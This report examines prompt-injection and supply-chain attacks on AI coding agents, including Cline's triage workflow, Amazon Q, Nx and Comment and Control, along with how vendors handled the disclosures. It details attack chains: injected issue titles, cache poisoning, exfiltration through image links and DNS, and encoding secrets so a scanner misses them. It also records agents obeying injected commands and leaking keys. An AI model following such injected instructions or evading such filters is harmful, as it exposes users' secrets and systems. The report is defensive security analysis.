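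| Incident | How the attacker got in | What the prompt was for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Code in a pull request, which an automated build ran | Telling an agent to wipe the user's computer |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Shell commands in a pull request's title | Telling the victim's own AI tools to look for secrets |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably a prompt injection in an issue's title | Getting in |

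### From Cline's issue tracker to its release process

On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow that used Anthropic's claude-code-action to run Claude Code on every new issue. The action normally ignores people without write access, but Cline switched that check off and let the agent run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the result as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

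The security researcher who found the flaw, Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an outsider could get from there to Cline's releases:

1. The outsider opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package before it continues. The workflow puts the title straight into the prompt.
2. Claude installs the package. Its address appears to be in Cline's own repository but leads to code in the attacker's copy. The package starts a script during installation, so the model has no chance to inspect what runs.
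3. The triage job can't change Cline's code or publish anything. But it shares a cache, a store of files that saves time in later jobs, with the project's other workflows. The script fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then stores altered files under the same names.
4. At night, the job that publishes test versions of Cline loads the altered files. This job holds the publishing tokens, and the attacker's code copies them.

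The third step became easier in November 2025, when GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once every 24 hours. An attacker can now finish within a single run of the triage job.

Anyone holding the stolen tokens could also publish Cline's regular releases. Microsoft's extension marketplace and OpenVSX, an open alternative, tie a token to a publisher rather than a single extension. On npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, Cline published test and regular versions of its command-line tool under one package name. Cline told Khan that its regular releases needed a maintainer's approval, but someone with a token can publish without that approval.

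Khan tried the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, installed the package every time. The instruction in the injected title wasn't obviously harmful, since real projects often tell contributors to install a tool first. The attack closely resembles the helper-program attack that Willison thought Claude Code's auto mode might miss. Leaving on the setting that Cline switched off would have protected it better than its choice of model did.

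### Warning, silence and repair

Khan's account and Cline's post-mortem cover most of the timeline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) adds the events of late January from public GitHub records, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) describes how the security company StepSecurity noticed the altered package.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
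| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan sends two more emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, and receives only a ticket number |
| 28 January | An account named glthub-actions opens an issue with an injected title, and closes it about five minutes later |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
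| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | Someone anonymous tells Khan that they have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwards this to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool with the npm token |
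| 17 February, 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitoring flags the release |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, and soon afterwards has withdrawn 2.3.0 and revoked the right token |

The npm token still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong one on 9 February. Staff checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether revoked credentials still work, and it has stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

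The two accounts agree on the flaw and on the 39 days that the report went unanswered. However, Cline's post-mortem omits the 10 February warning, which gave the company a week's notice that a token might still be valid. Cline says it replaced the OpenVSX token on 9 February, but the anonymous sender claimed a day later that the token still worked, and the accounts don't resolve this conflict. Cline audited every extension release from the period and found no unauthorised releases.

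### Four thousand downloads

The altered package contained the normal Cline program plus one instruction that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the package. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes the security company Socket, which puts Cline's usual npm traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week. That is about 4,300 in eight hours, so nearly everyone who installed the tool in that window probably got the altered version.

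The number of affected computers is less certain because one automated build system can download a package many times. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Cline calls the payload benign and says it delivered no malicious code to anyone. Likhith calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous because it has broad access to the machine and keeps running in the background after the user removes Cline. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but it was probably irrelevant, since it affected only versions before 2026.1.29 and the altered package requested the latest one. StepSecurity sells protection against such packages, and Cline has reason to play the incident down. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and nobody has reported an attacker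 using these copies. But people who installed one coding tool got a second agent they hadn't asked for, and whoever published the package could just as easily have included a program that steals passwords.

Far more people could have been affected, because the nightly job also held the tokens for Cline's editor extension, which can update itself. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, according to Khan. A triage workflow at a small company therefore put a great many developers at risk, including many who had never looked at Cline's repository.

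### The gap between the injection and the theft

Nobody has published proof that the injected issue led to the theft. Cline's post-mortem describes the attack as something an outsider "could" do and does not state how the token was stolen. Before the package appeared, Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the triage workflow had been the entry point. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the method of theft "has not been publicly confirmed".

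Bargury found the strongest evidence by recovering the deleted issue from GH Archive. Its title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from glthub-actions's copy of Cline's repository. The package's installation script fetched and ran a second script. The attacker's pages have since disappeared and Bargury couldn't recover the second script, so there is no public record of it altering the cache.

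Three days after the issue, the nightly jobs began to fail in a way Khan recognised as typical of Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate cache attacks. It then emerged that someone had a working token. Together with the recovered issue, this evidence makes prompt injection by far the most likely start of the attack, but only Cline's internal logs could settle the question. The public evidence about who published the package is weaker. Bargury attributes both the theft and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence, but the records directly link that account only to the issues.

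The attacker copied Khan's wording, which was visible in a public repository where Khan had tested the attack. The injected issue came 12 days before Khan's public disclosure, so the disclosure didn't give the attacker the idea. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, partly because the same account had just attacked a test repository that New Relic, a software company, had set up for researchers. If so, the attacker went well beyond research by sending an altered package to Cline's users.

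### Prompts as payloads in the Amazon Q and Nx attacks

In July 2025 an attacker added code to the VS Code extension of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the code included a prompt telling an agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. The extension had more than 950,000 installs, according to HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon’s AI Assistant* (2025).

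The attacker claimed to have simply submitted a pull request. According to an AWS (2025) bulletin on CodeBuild, Amazon's build service, CodeBuild could automatically run code from a stranger's pull request, and that code could read an access token from the build machine's memory. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that the token had broader rights than it should have had, so the attacker could change the extension's code directly. The attacker did not need to trick a model to do this.

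The wiping prompt failed, though accounts of the failure differ. AWS says a syntax error kept the malicious code from executing. Wiz's *CodeBreach* says the payload did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. SC Media reports that the attacker claimed to have included the defect deliberately, to see whether Amazon would admit the breach. According to McLaughlin, AWS says no customers lost data.

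Amazon's build process contained a mistake similar to Cline's. Both companies let an automated job process a stranger's contribution, and an attacker could use that job to obtain a credential for changing the product. Cline's job happened to use a language model, whereas Amazon's ran the contributed code directly.

In the attack on Nx, a software build tool with about 6 million installs a week, the attackers' prompts did run. One Nx workflow put pull request titles into a shell command, so anyone could write commands in a title and have them run with the project's permissions. The attackers used this to steal an npm token and publish malicious versions of several packages, which stayed online for four hours on 26 August 2025, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* (2025). Here too there was a public warning. Khan had posted about the flaw on the day Nx introduced it, five days before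 the malicious release, and Nx's attempt to remove it the next day left the vulnerable workflow accessible, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025).

An ordinary script in the packages collected passwords and access tokens and posted them in public repositories under the victims' own accounts. More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed this way, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories, and GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked secrets, counted 10,767.

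The script also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's machine. It started whichever it found with the usual approval prompts turned off, and asked for a list of files likely to contain secrets. This isn't prompt injection as defined here, because the malware gave the tool its instructions directly, as a user would. But it does show how 2025 tools responded to hostile requests on real developers' machines:

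- Between a third (GitGuardian) and a half (Wiz) of the victims had at least one such tool installed.
- Claude refused in almost a quarter of cases. Refusals increased when the attackers changed the prompt to describe the task as authorised "penetration testing".
- Of 366 systems where the malware targeted AI tools, 95 produced the requested list. Many of the lists that Wiz examined contained only harmless files from Nx itself.
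- The files taken with the tools' help contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the whole attack.

The AI tools therefore added little to the harm. The ordinary script was already written to find the most valuable tokens and, unlike the AI tools, could not refuse to do so.

Legitimate npm releases of both Nx and Cline came with a signed record of where and how they were built. The malicious releases lacked this record, which helped people spot the attacks, but npm still installs packages that don't have one.

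### Two incidents in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 someone placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace Cursor runs for its editor. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimates it affected at most 5,000 users. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to open a route for remote login, but the remote login attempt would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

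The attacker uploaded the malicious Claude Code extension from Anthropic's verified account on Cursor's marketplace. An Anthropic employee wrote that the attacker had used access to the marketplace and that nobody had broken into Anthropic's own systems. By 2 November neither company had disclosed how the attacker got that access. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the incident as a supply chain attack, and nothing published so far points to prompt injection.

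The other October case did involve an injection, but no known harm. Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but contained instructions for Codex to change its settings, connect to the attacker's MCP server and install a malicious npm package. Forever's product blocked the package before installation. When the researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, so the file would probably have worked as an attack. They didn't know how the file had reached the folder, but a website can save one there without the user clicking anything. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

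### Why known incidents don't give a rate

The Cline theft came to light largely because someone used the token openly. The attacker had closed the injected issue within minutes and changed its title to "user error", and both the issue and the account later disappeared. Khan noticed the odd failures in the release jobs only while checking Cline's logs for signs of an attack. A thief who took only the Anthropic key from the triage job and used it sparingly might have left nothing for an outsider to find. If the repository had been private, GH Archive would not have had a copy of the issue either.

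Victims often don't know they have been attacked. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations whose data had leaked, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of being affected. Yet that attack was conspicuous, because it left stolen secrets in public repositories with a recognisable name. A less visible injection against one small project would be much harder to notice, so the number of published incidents is a minimum, and nobody knows how many more there have been.

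## How large and smaller providers handle reported flaws

Cline left a warning about a flaw in its triage workflow unanswered for 39 days, and an attacker probably exploited the flaw in that time. One case can't show whether smaller providers generally respond worse than large ones. A researcher who reported similar flaws to many providers in the same year offers a fairer comparison.

### The Month of AI Bugs

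Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, spent much of 2025 attacking AI agents and published the results that August in 29 posts on his blog, Embrace the Red. *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* reports that every coding agent he reviewed had flaws. Many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering.

Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists the posts by product. Twelve concern large vendors' products, 15 concern smaller providers' products, and the other two don't focus on one product. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) summarises the first 15 posts. A dash in the table means neither list gives the detail.

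| Product | Maker | Report and reply | Known outcome | Published in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI (large) | – | – | 2nd |
| Claude Code | Anthropic (large) | – | CVE number | 11th |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft (large) | – | CVE number | 12th |
| Jules | Google (large) | – | – | 13th–15th |
| Amazon Q, Kiro | Amazon (large) | – | Security bulletin in October | After the 15th |
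| Cursor | Anysphere (smaller) | – | CVE number | 4th |
| Amp | Amp (smaller) | – | Three flaws fixed by publication | 5th and later |
| Devin | Cognition (smaller) | Reported 6 April; acknowledged, then silence | No fix known at publication | 6th–8th |
| OpenHands | OpenHands (smaller) | – | – | 9th–10th |
| Windsurf | Windsurf (smaller) | Reported 30 May; acknowledged, then silence | Fixes promised later, without a date | After the 15th |
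| Cline | Cline (smaller) | – | Unfixed at publication | After the 15th |

Cognition and Windsurf confirmed receipt of Rehberger's reports within days but did not answer his later questions, according to Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* and *Hijacking Windsurf*. He waited about four months for Cognition and nearly three for Windsurf before publishing, and withheld some details of the Windsurf attack because users were still exposed.

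A second team, the security company HiddenLayer (2025), had the same experience with Windsurf. It found that instructions in a README could make the agent find a secret key and send it to an outside server, even with automatic execution switched off. HiddenLayer wrote to Windsurf on 1 August, followed up two weeks later, and published on 17 October without receiving a reply. That October, OX Security told both Windsurf and Cursor about outdated browser code in their editors, and only Cursor answered.

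Windsurf was in turmoil at the time. Its chief executive and other core staff had left, and Cognition bought the company in July 2025. The two products in the table whose vendors most clearly failed to respond therefore had the same owner by the time Rehberger published, which makes them weaker evidence about smaller providers than products from two unrelated companies would be. Rehberger also writes on the project's website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), that he wanted to draw attention to unresponsive vendors, so he may have given them more space.

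### One leak in seven products

Some flaws appeared in several products, which makes the companies' responses easier to compare. In the most common one, injected text makes the agent read a secret and write an image link in the chat window, with the secret in the image's web address. The chat window loads the image automatically, which sends the secret to the attacker's server. A maker can prevent this by loading images only from trusted sites, which doesn't require improving the model.

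| Product | Maker's size | State of the image leak |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Large | Found in 2024 and fixed promptly |
| Jules | Large | Vulnerable in Rehberger's tests; repair unknown |
| Amp | Smaller | Fixed by August 2025 |
| Devin | Smaller | No fix known in August 2025 |
| Windsurf | Smaller | Unfixed in August 2025 |
| Cline | Smaller | Unfixed in August 2025 |
| CodeGPT | Smaller | Unfixed in late August 2025 |

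Embrace the Red's *Cline* contrasts Cline's leak with the similar one that Microsoft had fixed. CodeGPT, an editor extension, is the least-known product in the table. The security company VerSprite writes in *Another Day, Another Leak* that it reported the flaw to CodeGPT's maker and never received an acknowledgment. A new version released after the report was still vulnerable.

The leak isn't difficult to fix. VS Code already has a list of trusted sites, and Rehberger suggested that Windsurf, which is built on VS Code, use it. The makers that left the leak open probably lacked time, staff or interest more than a technical solution. Microsoft fixed its leak quickly, while four leaks at smaller providers stayed open. This is consistent with large vendors responding better, but seven products are too few to establish it, and Amp did as well as Microsoft.

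Amp also did better than Google on invisible characters, which can carry instructions that a developer doesn't see. Embrace the Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that both Amp and Amazon Q remove these characters in the application. Windsurf and Google's Jules were still vulnerable to this attack when Rehberger tested them.

Another leak affected Claude Code, Amazon Q and Cline. All three let the agent run simple network commands without approval, and an injected instruction could put a secret into the address the command looks up. The flaw in Claude Code has a CVE number. Mindgard reported the flaw in Cline to the company on 27 August 2025 and published it on 18 November (*Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS*, 2025).

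### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described an attack that worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Guan (2026) calls it *Comment And Control* because the attacker uses GitHub both to give the agent commands and to collect what the agent steals. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped extend the attack from Anthropic's product to the other two.

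| Product | Where the attacker writes | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | A hidden comment in an issue that a maintainer assigns to the agent | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

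Anthropic's product reviews pull requests for security problems. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt and gave the agent a shell (a program for running commands) and access to every secret in the job. Claude followed the injected command and included the stolen keys in its review, which the workflow posted publicly. The theft works only if the project makes its secrets available to jobs started by an outsider's pull request. Guan notes that such projects exist but doesn't say how many.

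Copilot was harder to attack, because GitHub had added three protections around the agent. All three failed:

- GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the commands that the agent ran. But those commands could read the secrets from other running processes, a weakness that Meged also found in Gemini CLI.
- A scanner looked for secrets in the agent's changes before the agent uploaded them. Guan's instructions had the agent encode the stolen text first, so it no longer contained the patterns the scanner recognised.
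- A firewall blocked most outside sites but had to allow GitHub. The agent put the encoded secrets in a pull request, where an attacker could download them.

GitHub's removal of HTML comments evidently didn't stop Guan's hidden comment either.

All three vendors eventually accepted the reports. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan took apart Copilot's compressed code and showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of theft. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity but paid $100.

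The fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added new instructions but left the agent with the same tools, and that Anthropic blocked one command when it could have limited the agent to the tools needed for a review. He believes the attack still works in principle, but SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so he is judging from the design.

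Lyons (2026) reported in *The Register* article *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Guan knew of users who had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never find out that it was vulnerable. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* notes that vulnerability scanners can't flag a flaw that has no CVE number. This matters most to small projects, since a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to follow security news and may depend on automatic alerts.

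The vendors didn't reply to Lyons. In GitHub's case, an advisory would have helped customers less, because the Copilot agent runs on GitHub's servers and customers have no version to update. But projects choose which version of Anthropic's action to run, and Anthropic changed its code to block the command, so it could have named the first fixed version in an advisory.

### Google's advisory for Gemini CLI

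Nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory, with the maximum severity rating of 10.0, for two other flaws in the same Gemini product (GitHub Advisory Database, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026).

The first was that Gemini CLI, when it ran without a user present, trusted whatever folder it started in and loaded settings from there. An outsider could supply those settings through a pull request. According to the security company Novee, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the attacker's commands then ran before the agent's sandbox had started. The attack did not require the model to follow any malicious instructions.

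The second problem did involve prompt injection. Gemini CLI has a mode that skips approval prompts, and Google advised projects using it on issues filed by strangers to list the few commands the agent could run. But in that mode the program ignored which shell commands were listed, so if a project had allowed even one harmless shell command, an injected instruction could run any shell command.

Google named the affected and repaired versions, credited the researchers and explained what maintainers should check. The GitHub component downloads the latest Gemini CLI by default, so most projects should have received the fix automatically. Maintainers who had pinned an older version had to upgrade it themselves. Google also warned that some workflows might fail silently until maintainers adjusted the settings. Maintainers whose workflows process text from strangers still have to follow Google's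 hardening guidance before marking the folder as trusted.

The advisory had no CVE number when The Hacker News covered it. A later notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537.

The Next Web attributes the silence over Comment and Control to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. But Google's advisory describes a prompt injection flaw in the ordinary format, with a cause, affected versions and a fix, which weakens that explanation. The format works poorly only when the fix is a better model or a stronger warning in the prompt, because neither establishes a clear point at which the product becomes safe.

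### Disclosure policies and the AI Agent Index

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors' published policies on receiving reports of flaws. They took the vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner and removed duplicates.

| Way to report a flaw | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| Programme that pays bounties | 40% |
| Disclosure programme without payment | 16% |
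| Only a contact address or similar | 8% |
| None found | 36% |

Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model providers did much better than the rest, as 8% of them offered no way to report a flaw and 48% mentioned AI. The sample covers all kinds of AI products but leaves out most very small makers. In Wang and colleagues' scan of workflows, more than half of the repositories they prioritised had no private channel for reporting flaws.

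Fourteen policies mentioned prompt injection; ten accepted reports about it and four excluded them. By contrast, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, as did all eight that mentioned getting around authorisation. Researchers may therefore do better to report the harm an injection causes, such as a stolen key, than the injection itself. Anthropic's reaction to Guan fits this pattern. The company asked whether the attack could steal credentials and raised the severity after he showed that it could.

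A provider's policy on reporting AI flaws doesn't always match how it handles them. Piao and colleagues put Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in the group that most actively encourages reports about AI, yet none of the three published an advisory for Comment and Control. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company had fixed injection flaws and published advisories for them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the makers of 30 widely used agents had published by the end of 2025. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries (56%). Eighteen agents had a bounty or disclosure programme, nine had documented isolation from the rest of the computer, and seven had documented defences against prompt injection. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

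Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in one. This is good evidence that the largest AI companies publish more, but Staufer and colleagues didn't test any product, and a company may have protections it doesn't describe. The index also leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and most of the companies it covers are too large or too well known to represent small providers. An agent qualified if it drew heavy public interest, or if its maker was worth at least $1 billion or was prominent in AI safety commitments.

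### Ten providers compared

The next table shows what these providers offer people who report flaws, and what protects their users by default. "Unknown" doesn't mean that a provider lacks something. The entries on approvals and isolation describe particular versions, some from 2025, and may be out of date.

| Provider | Reporting channel | Bounty | Advisories for agent flaws | Published injection tests | Default approvals and isolation |
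|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HackerOne | Yes | Some | Yes | Claude Code screens actions automatically; isolation documented |
| OpenAI | Yes, with a separate route for model issues | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Codex's GitHub component limits the agent's rights; approvals unknown |
| Google | Reward programme, with a separate one for abuse | Yes | Some | Yes | Gemini CLI has a sandbox and needs explicit trust in automated runs |
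| Microsoft and GitHub | Yes; GitHub uses HackerOne | Yes | Some | Unknown | Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall and filters secrets; approvals unknown |
| Amazon | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Kiro asks before some risky commands; isolation unknown |
| Cursor | Email and a private HackerOne programme | Yes | Some | Unknown | Sandbox; some commands run without approval |
| Cognition (Devin) | Email | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Remote machine; no approvals in cloud sessions |
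| Cline | Disclosure programme | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Some commands ran without approval in 2025; isolation unknown |
| OpenHands | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Large and smaller providers differ most clearly in the prompt injection tests they publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all release results, mostly because they train models and publish safety reports with them. A company that builds on another company's model can cite its supplier's results, but those don't cover its own harness.

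A reporting channel does not guarantee a fix. Cognition promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and fix confirmed flaws as quickly as possible. In 2025 it took a few days to acknowledge a report from Rehberger, who then ran into trouble when he asked about the fix. Cline's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* invites reports through a disclosure programme. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* lists the unauthorised release of February 2026 and a separate flaw that let websites send prompts to running agents.

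Cursor's process failed at several points in a case that didn't involve prompt injection. On Windows, Cursor looked for the Git program inside the project folder, so opening a hostile project could run the attacker's program. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives the timeline:

1. Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. An automatic invitation to Cursor's bounty programme failed to go out, and a month passed before Cursor's security chief replied.
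2. HackerOne, which runs the programme, closed the new report in January as out of scope. It reopened the report the same day, after reproducing the flaw.
3. HackerOne confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard's later requests for news brought no answer from Cursor.
4. Mindgard published on 14 July 2026, 211 days after the first report, with the flaw still present in the latest version it had tested.

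Mindgard sells security testing, so it has an interest in publicizing flaws, but the dates it gives are specific and the flaw is easy to reproduce. During the same seven months, Cursor finished fixing the Git hooks flaw that Novee had reported. It later fixed the flaw in its built-in browser within three weeks, so the same company can fix one flaw quickly and stay silent about another for months.

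Default protections also differ, but not consistently with provider size. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks* criticises Devin for running tools without approval in cloud sessions, where injected instructions can reach any secrets the user has loaded. Devin at least runs on a remote machine, whereas Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* finds that Windsurf runs tools on the developer's own computer with no sandbox and no check for injected text. Windsurf has strong compliance credentials for its servers, but these do little to protect an individual developer whose laptop the agent controls.

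### When a vendor blames the settings

Vendors often reply that a reported attack depends on how the user configured the product. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the review action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends requiring a maintainer's approval for outside contributors. Piao and colleagues found that Google excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) partly because they affect only the user's own session, and that OpenAI argues that problems in a model are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

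There is a good case for this position. A coding agent has to run commands to be useful, and only a project's maintainers know which contributors they trust. If a vendor treated every injected instruction that its agent obeyed as a vulnerability, its security staff would keep receiving variations of a problem that nobody can fully solve. Users also switch off protections that work. Cline disabled the check that would have kept strangers from starting its triage agent, and Anthropic could hardly have prevented that without removing the option.

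Guan responds that Anthropic, not the projects he attacked, made the dangerous choice to give a code reviewer a full shell and all the job's secrets, which a reviewer doesn't need. He wants vendors to list the tools an agent may use, because blocking individual commands leaves others that do the same thing. Rehberger's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the paper that followed his series, argues more broadly that the industry is getting used to insecure designs while shifting responsibility to end users.

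Vendors sometimes change their minds about which flaws count as security issues. When Rehberger showed that injected text could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker, Anthropic first called this a model safety issue and told users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. It later accepted that such leaks qualify as security reports, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

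The vendors' argument is convincing when a user has overridden a safe default, as Cline did, but much weaker when the default is unsafe or the warning rules out an obvious use of the product. Many projects want an automatic security review because they don't know the contributor. Vendors can also predict that most users won't add protection themselves, since few maintainers in Wang and colleagues' study had done so.

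### Does size explain the difference?

Large vendors are better placed to handle reports, because someone has to read each one, reproduce the attack, write a fix and test it. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before. That covers all of Microsoft's products, but no small toolmaker can match it. The same article describes AI systems finding bugs faster than people can, which has strained even the largest programmes. A team of three developers that receives dozens of plausible reports a week may have to stop other work to read them. Piao and colleagues' figures and the silence of Windsurf, Cognition and CodeGPT all fit the explanation that smaller providers lack the resources to handle reports.

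Well-funded providers don't always respond well, though. Mindgard says Cursor has more than 7 million active users and a reported price of $60 billion, so Cursor could have afforded to answer. Despite its resources, GitHub initially dismissed Guan's report on Copilot.

Other evidence suggests that a product's design matters more than its maker's size. Devin, Jules and OpenHands come from very different organisations, but Rehberger found similar leaks in all three. Each let an agent read untrusted text and contact outside servers with little supervision. GitHub added three extra protections to Copilot, but Guan still got past them because the agent held valuable credentials while reading a stranger's text. A small provider can avoid much of this risk cheaply by giving the agent fewer secrets and tools. Willison thinks most of the flaws left unfixed in Rehberger's series were ones where a fix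 would have made the product much less useful. If so, more security staff would not have fixed them unless the provider also accepted a less capable product.

How much damage an injection can do seems to depend more on a tool's design than on the provider's size, but size seems to matter more for whether a researcher who reports a flaw gets an answer. Design and size also interact, because a large vendor's unsafe default reaches many small projects that have no security staff to notice it.

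Supporters of small open-source projects can argue that anyone can read the code, propose a repair and check whether it works, and that a small team can release the repair without going through several departments. Guan had to reconstruct part of Copilot's code to prove his point to GitHub, but for Anthropic's open-source action he could quote the line that inserted the title into the prompt. Once Khan had published the flaw in Cline's workflow, Cline removed it within 30 minutes.

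But Cline hadn't responded for weeks before those 30 minutes, and its image leak was also unfixed when Rehberger published. Public code makes a fast repair possible only if someone is paying attention. Some large vendors also publish their code. Staufer and colleagues list seven agents with open-source frameworks or harnesses, including Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. None of these sources measures repair times across enough small projects to show whether they usually fix flaws faster.

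### Why a high CVE count may be a good sign

A flaw gets a CVE number only if someone finds it, reports it, and persuades the vendor or another authorised body to publish it. A product's CVE count therefore depends on how closely people examine it and how openly its flaws are disclosed, as well as on the quality of the code. If one company publishes eight of the 10 known flaws in its product and a competitor publishes one of 20, a buyer comparing CVE counts would choose the competitor, even though its product has more known flaws.

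For the flaws published in the Month of AI Bugs, Rehberger's list and Willison's summary together show CVE numbers for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, but none for Devin or Windsurf, whose makers had stopped answering Rehberger. In the Bad Vibes audit, large vendors' products had more reports but fewer CVE numbers than smaller providers' products. Comment and Control led to no new CVE numbers for any of the three vendors it affected.

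Whether a flaw gets a CVE number also depends on the type of product. Developers who run a program on their own computers need to know which version is safe. A company that runs its agent on its own servers can fix the flaw for everyone at once and may see no reason to request a number. Cloud agents such as Devin and Jules can therefore look safer than command-line tools with similar weaknesses.

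A count of zero flaws is the hardest to interpret, because the maker may be careful, may never have been examined, or may not reply to reports. A developer choosing a tool would learn more from whether its maker publishes dated advisories with fixed versions and how long recent fixes took.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software in the EU, wherever they are based, to report any vulnerability in their product that an attacker is actively exploiting. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. Both reports go through a shared platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

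| Deadline | What the maker must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the problem | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | A fuller notification, including steps that users can take |
| 14 days after a repair is available (exploited vulnerability) | A final report |
| One month after the 72-hour notification (severe incident) | A final report |

The maker must also tell affected users, and where necessary explain how they can protect themselves.

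Small companies have the same deadlines as Microsoft. The only concession is that authorities can't fine companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets for missing the 24-hour warning deadline. The Act doesn't cover a volunteer who publishes an open-source add-on without any commercial activity, but selling a paid version can bring the maintainer under it. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

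A two-person company that sells an AI editor would therefore need someone who can recognise an attack and send a first report within a day, even at weekends. Cline's compromise would probably count as a severe incident if it happened now, because someone used the company's own release channel to install software that users hadn't asked for. The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace appeared after the reporting duty began, so the authorities may have received a report, but they don't have to publish it.

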